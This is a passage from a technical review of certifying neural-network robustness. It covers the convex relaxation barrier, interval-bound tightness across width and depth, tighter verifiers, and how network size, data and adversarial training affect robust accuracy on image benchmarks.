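A relaxation is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Verifiers tend to use convex relaxations because they can minimise over them efficiently. For one unstable ReLU with input z, the smallest convex relaxation is a triangle. The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides, and the line joining the graph's endpoints forms the upper side.

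Salman and colleagues proved that many verifiers, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, can do no better than a verifier that uses the full triangle for every neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to a family of methods that start from the dual problem, a companion optimisation problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original one.

The two-neuron network from earlier illustrates the barrier. Its margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ and never falls below 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have an input and output of 1. The triangle allows each output to be as high as 1.5, because the point (1, 1.5) lies on the upper line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). A method that relaxes neurons one at a time has to allow both outputs to be 1.5 together, so it can't rule out a margin of −0.5, however it chooses its lines.

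Salman and colleagues computed the barrier directly to see how much it matters in practice. They solved separate optimisation problems for each neuron's lower and upper bounds, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The "fast method" is an earlier linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter, and the next two columns give the certified accuracy at the barrier and with the mixed-integer program, which the barrier does not limit.

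| Training | ε | Fast method | At the barrier | Mixed-integer program | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |

On the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, the mixed-integer program proved 12.9 percentage points more of the images robust than the barrier allows. No verifier that only relaxes neurons one at a time could prove that those additional images are robust. For the adversarially trained network, the difference was 27.2 points. Both figures are lower bounds because the program ran out of time on some images.

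Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius they could prove at the barrier with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven radius on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times as large on CIFAR-10. They used only ten images from each dataset because the computation took so long.

One of several ways past the barrier is to constrain neurons jointly, as the earlier constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 did for the two-neuron network.

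*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating one neuron at a time. The method bounds a neuron's output using its separate inputs, not just their weighted sum z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast verifier using such inequalities proved robustness more often than the best possible verifier limited by the barrier.

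Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for all values the network can actually produce but exclude some values the relaxation allows. A verifier can obtain them from its own search, as the 2024 verifier BICCOS does. If branch and bound has settled the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are both on, the verifier can require a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 in the remaining cases, where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' on-off variables.

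Splitting also gets past the barrier, because fixing a neuron as on or off shrinks its triangle to a straight line. But all these methods take extra time. Chiu and colleagues note that branch-and-bound and cutting-plane methods help most at small radii and usually help less at larger ones, as the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly.

### What width and depth do to interval bounds

Mao and colleagues measured how much precision interval bounds lose in networks of different widths and depths. They define the tightness of a network as

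tightness = width of the smallest correct output interval / width of the interval that the verifier computes.

A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. For the ten rotations it is 1/32, or about 0.03.

For a network without ReLUs, we can compute both widths from the weights. With ReLUs, finding the smallest correct interval is as hard as exact verification, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. They compare how fast the two intervals grow as a tiny perturbation set around an image expands, before any neuron switches on or off. On a small MNIST network, local tightness differed from exact tightness by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

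Requiring interval bounds to be perfectly tight greatly restricts a network. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, all paths from a given input to a given output must have effects of the same sign. Two successive 45° rotations break this rule because the first input affects the first output by +1/2 through one middle value and by −1/2 through the other. These effects cancel, but interval bounds add their sizes and count the total as 1. In a perfectly tight network of this kind with ten inputs and ten outputs, if all weights and input-output effects are nonzero, the signs of only 19 of the 100 effects can be chosen freely.

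Their theorems on width and depth describe networks without ReLUs before training, when the weights are random. With two layers and a middle layer of d neurons, the ratio of the average widths is approximately

√(π/(2d)).

Interval bounds get looser as networks get wider because they ignore cancellation between neurons. When d effects have random signs, they mostly cancel, so their actual sum grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. For d = 500, the ratio of the first sum to the second is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Four times as many neurons would double that factor. In wide networks with ReLUs, the ratio is about √2 times higher, since only half the neurons are on.

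Depth reduces tightness much more than width does. If every middle layer has at least 500 neurons, a network with L layers has a tightness of at most 0.056 to the power L/2, with the exponent rounded down to a whole number. This limit is about 0.003 for four layers and less than one in a million for ten.

These results concern interval bounds, so they don't imply that the bounds of CROWN or α,β-CROWN deteriorate at the same rate. They help explain why interval bounds alone proved almost nothing for Li and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training doesn't necessarily fix the problem, since a four-layer CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained this way at ε = 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001.

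### Why width helped and depth stopped helping

Training the same architecture directly on interval bounds gave a tightness of 0.803. This training favors weights that keep the intervals narrow, but restricts what the network can learn. Standard accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for the adversarially trained network.

Mao and colleagues used this training to test the effects of width and depth on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They first trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. That share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more complicated functions and so should fit the training images better. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and rose again in deeper networks.

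They then kept the standard seven layers and varied the width from 0.5 to 16 times the usual. The certified share rose with each increase in width, though by less each time, and tightness gradually declined.

One explanation is that extra layers loosen the bounds exponentially, so training has to restrict the weights more tightly to compensate. Past seven layers, the harm from this restriction apparently outweighs the benefit of extra depth. Extra width loosens the bounds much more slowly, so the network keeps more of its added capacity.

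Wider layers can also keep the intervals narrower. Suppose one layer compresses a large image into k values and the next rebuilds the image from them. If the directions of compression are random, the intervals typically end up about 2k/π times as wide as they began, even when the rebuilt image is perfect. For k = 50 this is 32 times, and even the smallest correct intervals are about 5.6 times as wide. A layer with as many neurons as the image has values can copy each value without widening the intervals.

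The depth experiment counted only images that interval bounds could certify, so we can't tell whether networks deeper than seven layers were less robust or just harder to certify with intervals. Deeper networks can also be harder to train for unrelated reasons.

The results on width come from running a much stronger verifier, MN-BAB, on test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. MN-BAB combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. SABR and IBP-R are training methods that use interval bounds less strictly. All figures are certified accuracies.

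| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Interval bounds | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

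Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but in one setting accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. Most of the changes are below one percentage point, so different random seeds might reverse some of them. The improvement was much clearer in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers. At ε = 0.1, its certified accuracy rose from 67.71% with 100 neurons per layer to 73.77% with 200 and 79.89% with 400, even though its bounds became slightly looser, with tightness falling from 0.871 to 0.803.

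### What a tighter verifier recovers

If loose bounds cause the fall in certified accuracy, a tighter verifier should recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the networks. It can recover at most the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Chiu and colleagues test this most directly. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks, CNN-A and CNN-B, have the same types of layers but different widths, with about 6,200 and 16,600 neurons respectively. The perturbation set was an ℓ2 ball of radius 24/255, and the verifiers that used branch and bound had 150 seconds per image.

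| Measure | CNN-A (smaller) | CNN-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| Certified accuracy, α-CROWN | 7.5% | 0% |
| Certified accuracy, β-CROWN | 20% | 3% |
| Certified accuracy, SDP-CROWN | 49% | 49.5% |
| Certified accuracy, new verifier | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Certified accuracy, new verifier with branch and bound | 54% | 58% |
| Attacked accuracy | 55.5% | 59.5% |

As the network grows, certified accuracy falls from 20% to 3% with β-CROWN but rises from 54% to 58% with the new verifier and branch and bound. The larger network's certified accuracy is above the smaller one's attacked accuracy of 55.5%, so its robust accuracy on these images is higher, and the apparent fall came entirely from the verifier.

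The running times also fit the explanation. β-CROWN averaged 97 seconds per image on the smaller network and 143 on the larger one, close to the 150-second limit. The new verifier with branch and bound took 9 and 11 seconds.

Two MNIST networks, with about 4,800 and 48,000 neurons, differ in both width and depth. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, β-CROWN's certified accuracy dropped from 16.5% on the smaller network to 0% on the larger, where it used the full 150 seconds on every image. The new verifier with branch and bound certified 84.5% on the smaller network and 82.5% on the larger. Accuracy under attack was 84.5% and 84%, respectively, so robust accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

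This is a favourable test for the explanation. Box-shaped bounds fit ℓ2 balls particularly poorly, so a better verifier can improve on them more than it could with ℓ∞ balls. All four networks were also trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which makes the new verifier's bounds much tighter. Another limitation is that each comparison involves only one network of each size.

Chiu and colleagues also tested networks without Lipschitz training, though not at different sizes. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with about 6,200 neurons, certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 rose from 24% with β-CROWN to 61.5% with the new verifier and branch and bound. Accuracy under attack was 75.5%, so robustness remained undecided for 14% of the images. Loose bounds can therefore leave much of an ordinary network's robustness unproven. These results don't establish how much more a tighter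 verifier could prove on a network like the largest in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which has more than 35 times as many neurons.

Maleki and Adibi tested the effect of tighter bounds under ℓ∞ changes. Their cascade runs a fast linear relaxation first and uses slower semidefinite programming only on images the first method cannot certify. They applied it at ε = 0.1 to two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Grad-NN's training limited how quickly its scores could change, while LP-NN's training improved the bounds of the linear relaxation.

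| Network | Linear relaxation | Cascade | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| LP-NN | 82% | 88% | 88% |

LP-NN looks almost twice as robust as Grad-NN when both are verified with linear relaxation alone. With the cascade, both have a certified accuracy of 88%, and their robust accuracies differ by at most two points. The networks are the same size, so the comparison shows only how much the verifier matters.

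Semidefinite programming gave tighter proofs, but on its own it averaged about five and a half hours per image, even though these networks have only 500 hidden neurons. The cascade reduced this to just over three hours for Grad-NN and about one hour for LP-NN. It can also help when semidefinite programming fails. In one harder test, linear relaxation certified 14% of images and semidefinite programming certified 22%, partly because its solver often failed to converge. Together they certified 36%, and the upper bound was 48%.

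## Whether larger networks are themselves more fragile

Certified accuracy would also fall if larger networks had more counterexamples. They might rely on more features that are easy to disturb, or magnify small changes through more layers. But the arguments for this depend on the data, the image size or worst-case bounds, and not directly on the number of parameters. One theorem supports the opposite view, since it shows that a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly.

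### Many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show how a classifier can become more accurate and more fragile at the same time. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each weak feature equals 0.05y plus random noise with variance 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 52% of the time. If we average n such features, the mean is still 0.05y but the variance of the noise falls to 1/n, so the sign of the average is right with probability

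Φ(0.05√n),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Now let an attacker shift every feature by 0.1 against the label. The mean becomes −0.05y, and the average is usually wrong.

| Features averaged | No shift | Shift of 0.02 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| 100 | 69% | 62% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 83% | 6% |
| 3,072 | 99.7% | 95% | 0.3% |

A shift of 0.1 in each feature is small compared with that feature's noise, but the shifts add up across features, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums.

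Using more weak features lowers robust accuracy only when the shift is larger than 0.05. Against smaller shifts, it raises robust accuracy along with standard accuracy. This could explain why the largest CIFAR-10 network in Li and colleagues' benchmark did best under attack at a tiny radius, even though its average distance to an error was short.

Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the shift. A more accurate classifier has to use the weak features, which makes it fragile. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy must be right on at least four-fifths of the inputs whose strong feature is misleading, so on those inputs it follows the weak features. After a shift of 0.1, the weak features look as they would for the opposite label. The 95% of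 inputs with a correct strong feature now look like the misleading ones, and the classifier gets at least four-fifths of them wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

To apply this to model size, we have to assume that larger networks use more weak features. That is plausible, since larger networks are often more accurate and weak features are one way to gain accuracy. But a network's parameter count does not determine how many features it uses. A network with a billion parameters could use only the strong feature, while a linear classifier with 3,072 weights could use every weak one. Relatedly, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off, in the models it analyses, entirely to the non-robust features.

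Real images seem to contain weak features. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, adding features that were less correlated with the label raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found something similar in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of these components and trained two kinds of network on them, an ordinary one and one whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which makes it easy to certify. The certified figures are for changes of ℓ2 length up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

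| Components kept | Share of variation | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy with them. They are almost useless for robust classification, because a small change to the image can overwrite them. Given only these components, the constrained network could certify just 9% of even its training images. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 has accurate but fragile features, but it does not show that larger networks rely on them more, because the experiment varied the data and not the network's size.

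### Image size and model size

Larger networks often take larger images, so the effect of network size is easily confused with the effect of image size. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument also implies that a classifier with more inputs should be easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected that argument's estimate of how fast vulnerability grows with the number of inputs.

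Before training, programs usually give a neuron with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that its output stays in a reasonable range. If an attacker moves each input by ε in the worst direction, the output changes by about

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 4.4 for a 256 × 256 one. The larger image has 64 times as many values, and the effect is eight times as large.

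Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of their architecture. Adding pixels makes the output of these networks more sensitive on average, but adding layers or neurons does not. The proof relies on random starting weights and does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

In a test on trained networks, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. Standard accuracy did not change with image size, but the networks' sensitivity to input changes grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the input dimension, and the networks became easier to attack. Increasing the strength of adversarial training eventually removed this effect, but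 by then standard accuracy had begun to fall.

The enlarged images contain no new information, so the increase in fragility comes from the extra inputs. An attacker can change each copy of a pixel separately, and the network has to learn to treat the copies as one. Larger images could therefore account for some of the fragility in comparisons such as the one between 18 ImageNet networks.

Fragility can also increase while both sizes stay fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a network longer could slightly improve its standard accuracy while severely damaging its robustness.

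### Multiplying the layer norms

A deeper network passes each change through more layers, and each layer may magnify it. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change. ReLU never lengthens a change, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' norms, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains:

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_k‖.

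If every norm is 1.5, the bound is about 58 for ten layers and 3,325 for twenty. Norms above 1 are common. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the layer norms of ResNet18 and of a deep ReLU network often rose well above 1 during training.

An upper bound on a network's sensitivity can grow while the sensitivity itself stays the same. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4 for the pair, but together the layers leave every input unchanged. With ten such pairs, the bound is more than a million and the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. Multiplying the norms treats the direction each layer magnifies most as the direction the next layer also magnifies most, which need not be true.

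Measured bounds on the Lipschitz constant do not grow steadily with network size either. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) computed upper and lower bounds for convolutional and residual networks of increasing size. Both bounds peaked near the size at which networks could barely fit their training data, then fell as the networks grew further. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) presents similar curves for other networks, including vision transformers. One possible reason is that very large networks tend to have small weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) argues from this that their Lipschitz constants may not depend on size.

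Even the true Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness on its own. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a positive constant changes its Lipschitz constant but not its answers. In the earlier example, the lead is 2.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 5, so the label is safe for changes shorter than 0.42. Multiplying every score by ten raises the lead to 21 and the Lipschitz constant to 50, but the safe distance is still 0.42. A larger network is therefore more fragile only if its sensitivity grows faster than its margins.

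Real sensitivity can still grow with depth, and the layer norms may not show it. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) studied batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each neuron's outputs across a group of images processed together. They constructed networks in which every layer's weights have a norm of exactly 1, but the true Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth. Two groups of inputs start almost identical. In one, some of the values are exact combinations of others, and in the other, they differ very slightly from such combinations. Repeated rescaling magnifies this difference until the outputs are far apart, and a classifier that uses these outputs can then give different labels.

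This is a worst case, and when Soleymani and colleagues measured random pairs of nearby inputs in such a network, the differences between their outputs hardly grew with depth. The theorem also assumes the network computes the rescaling from the images it is currently processing. Classifiers in use normally take fixed values saved from training, which turns batch normalisation into an ordinary linear step. Soleymani and colleagues did find that a 56-layer ResNet was much more sensitive to noise that added new patterns to an image than to noise that only changed the strength of existing ones. But they did not compare different depths in that test, so it does not show that deeper classifiers are more fragile in practice.

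### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small networks face a limit of their own. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d input values. If it fits the training labels more closely than their noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels of n training images, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd, where d is the number of values in each image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p parameters, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant scales as √(nd/p), which is about 10 for 1.5 million parameters and 1 for 154 million. These values omit constants and so are meaningless on their own, but their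 ratio shows that a hundred times as many parameters lowers the limit tenfold.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine them.
- The model fits the training labels to below this noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and small changes to them have a limited effect on the output.
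- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. This is true of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. Let the labels be random, +1 or −1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its values cluster around their average. That average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so the function rarely outputs that label. The chance that it does so on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about

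exp(−nd/L²),

again ignoring constants.

A model can represent many functions, and only one of them has to fit. If there are N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single function, or exp(log N − nd/L²). If each of p parameters can take k distinguishable values, then N = kᵖ and log N = p log k. A fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p). A small model can represent too few functions for a smooth one to be likely to match the noise by chance.

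Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid the limit. Bubeck and Sellke show that it improves the bound by only a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

They also applied the formula to real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. Because the pixels of a photograph are not independent, they replaced the input dimension d with a smaller "effective" dimension. For MNIST, they estimated that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment, adversarially trained networks had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimates depend heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody knows precisely.

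Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law needs a limit on the size of the weights, by building three-layer networks with enormous weights that break it. For two-layer networks, however, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without this limit, up to one logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows extreme inputs to be more common. The same bound then holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that threshold the bound is weaker, and for some data this weaker bound is the best possible.

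Von Berg and colleagues adapted the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. A classifier that fits noisy labels again needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. They also estimated the distance for networks with at least 99% training accuracy, and found that it rose with width for fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They used attacks to find the label changes, so the true distances may be shorter.

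### Why enough parameters may not be enough

The law rules out small, smooth networks that fit noisy labels, but it leaves open whether training a large network will produce a smooth one. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues showed in 2023 that one simple kind of model, which trains only its last layer on top of random features, stays non-robust however large it becomes. Another kind, which approximates how very wide networks learn, becomes robust once it has about nd parameters.

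A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee correct labels on new images. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training image with its label, using n(d + 1) numbers. Near a stored image it outputs that image's label, and the output fades smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. The function is large enough to fit the data perfectly with a small Lipschitz constant. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so a new input is usually too far from every stored image and the function outputs zero, which makes it useless as a classifier.

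The law also does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise, so such a network could in principle be both small and smooth.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards it. Suppose the noise in the labels makes an average squared error of 0.25 unavoidable on new data, but a model has memorised enough noise to reach 0.16 on its training data. If its Lipschitz constant is L and an attacker can move each input by ρ, the output changes by at most Lρ. With Lρ = 0.05, the training error under attack is at most

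(√0.16 + 0.05)² = 0.2025.

On new data it is still at least 0.25. The model therefore looks at least 0.0475 more robust on its training data than it is on new data. The gap comes from memorising noise, and a small Lipschitz constant does not remove it.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower limits on L. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the limit grows like n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found without assuming isoperimetry. This limit is very weak for images, since 50,000^(1/3072) is about 1.004. When they consider only functions with small errors, the limit also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Neither result depends directly on the number of parameters, so they do not show whether larger networks have higher robust accuracy. Their analysis also uses squared error instead of classification accuracy,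 and their paper has no experiments.

### More data or more parameters

Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is a lack of training data. They construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no method can learn the robust one from a realistic number of examples.

Each input in the construction has 22 large features, which are randomly +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed table assigns a label to each of the 2²², or about 4.2 million, patterns of large features. The tiny feature is slightly positive if the label is +1 and slightly negative if it is −1. A classifier that uses the sign of the tiny feature is always right, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to reproduce the table instead, and the table is random, so the entries in the training data don't help predict the rest.

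A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of the patterns, and a learner can do no better than chance on the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, barely above chance. Every additional large feature doubles the number of patterns. A larger network could store more of the table, but its training data would still lack the labels of the unseen patterns.

Unlike entries in a random table, similar photographs usually have the same label. To test how the amount of data affects certified accuracy on images, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Certified accuracy also rose with the amount of data on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

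Adding computation without data helped much less. The supplement to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes training on up to a million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy kept rising as images were added, but the gains eventually shrank when the networks stayed the same size. This could mean size becomes the limit once there is enough data, though the artificial images may also have been of lower quality.

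The networks were already large enough to fit the original 50,000 training images. After 3,000 passes through the data, a fully connected network had nearly perfect certified accuracy on those images, even against changes about seven times as large as the usual radius, but it did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help if the amount of data grows by a few orders of magnitude.

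They also trained one architecture twice with different settings of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. One version had 93.2% standard accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and the other had 76.8% and 61.7%. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so the difference in certified accuracy came entirely from training.

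## How training for robustness changes the effect of size

Networks trained for robustness usually become more robust as they grow. But the gains are small for the extra computation, and they can disappear if the training settings stay the same or there is too little data. Researchers have tested four kinds of training at several network sizes. They evaluate adversarial training with attacks, which give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certified training and networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound provide proofs of robustness, while randomised smoothing provides a statistical guarantee.

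### The adversarial training objective

The loss that training reduces is usually cross-entropy. With two classes it equals

log(1 + e^(−margin)),

so a margin of 2.1 gives a loss of 0.12 and a margin of −0.2 gives 0.80. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the unaltered training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss in each image's perturbation set:

min over weights θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ].

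Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so PGD searches for an image with high loss and the network trains on the image it finds. The search can miss the worst image. If the smallest margin in the set is 0.3 but PGD gets no lower than 0.6, the network trains on a loss of 0.44 when the true worst case is 0.55. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which doesn't prove that the finished network is robust.

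### Wider networks gained accuracy and lost stability

Madry and colleagues, who proposed this objective in 2017, argued that robust classification needs a larger network. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes around them, so a boundary that avoids every box may need many bends. When they made a residual network ten times as wide, its standard accuracy and its accuracy under attack both improved on CIFAR-10.

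Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that width has two opposite effects. They wrote the training objective as the loss on the unaltered image plus λ times the extra loss that an attack can cause. They also measured stability, the share of images whose label an attack cannot change, whether or not that label is correct. A network is robust on an image only if its label is both correct and stable. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable but gets only 10% of CIFAR-10 right.

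Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at one, three, five and ten times a basic width. With λ fixed, standard accuracy rose with width. Stability fell at every step, though apparently by no more than about two percentage points in total. Accuracy under attack was slightly higher at five times the basic width than at ten.

They explain the drop in stability with a theorem about very wide, fully connected networks whose weights barely move during training. In such networks, their bound on how fast the loss can change with the input grows with the square root of the width. This is only an upper bound, but they also measured greater sensitivity in wider networks during training. The result is compatible with the law of robustness, which does not guarantee that training will make a large network smooth.

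Wu and colleagues propose raising λ as networks get wider. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network, where experiments are quick, and then kept that value for a large one. Wu and colleagues report that a larger λ lets wide networks use their extra capacity. Comparing sizes at one fixed λ can therefore understate how well large networks can perform.

Where the extra parameters are placed may also matter. Huang and colleagues reported in 2021 that reducing capacity in a network's last stage (the final group of layers) could improve accuracy under attack when the network was adversarially trained.

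### A scaling law for attacked accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied network size and the amount of data together. They trained eight residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The 50,000 original images are too few, so they used 5 to 100 million artificial images from generators of differing quality. They used almost every image only once in training each network.

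With perfectly realistic artificial images, their fitted formula for the loss under attack is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, and adding images shrinks only the second. Neither reduces E.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. With good artificial data, ten times as much computation should go into about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the least realistic images, the fitted optimum was about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images, because extra poor images help less.

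An earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% attacked accuracy, was too large for its data by this rule. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%. More parameters helped only when the data grew with them. The group's best network, which was larger and trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% attacked accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. In 2024, 73.71% was the highest attacked accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at this radius, up from 71.07%.

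According to the formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about that level would take 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used. An extrapolation this long is fragile because a small error in an exponent would change the estimate by a large factor. It also applies only to this type of network and training, so a better method could have a different limit.

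All these figures come from AutoAttack, and nobody has proved a comparable share of these networks' answers robust.

### Whether the attacked images still fit their labels

Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. At ε = 8/255, the correct label is supposed to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

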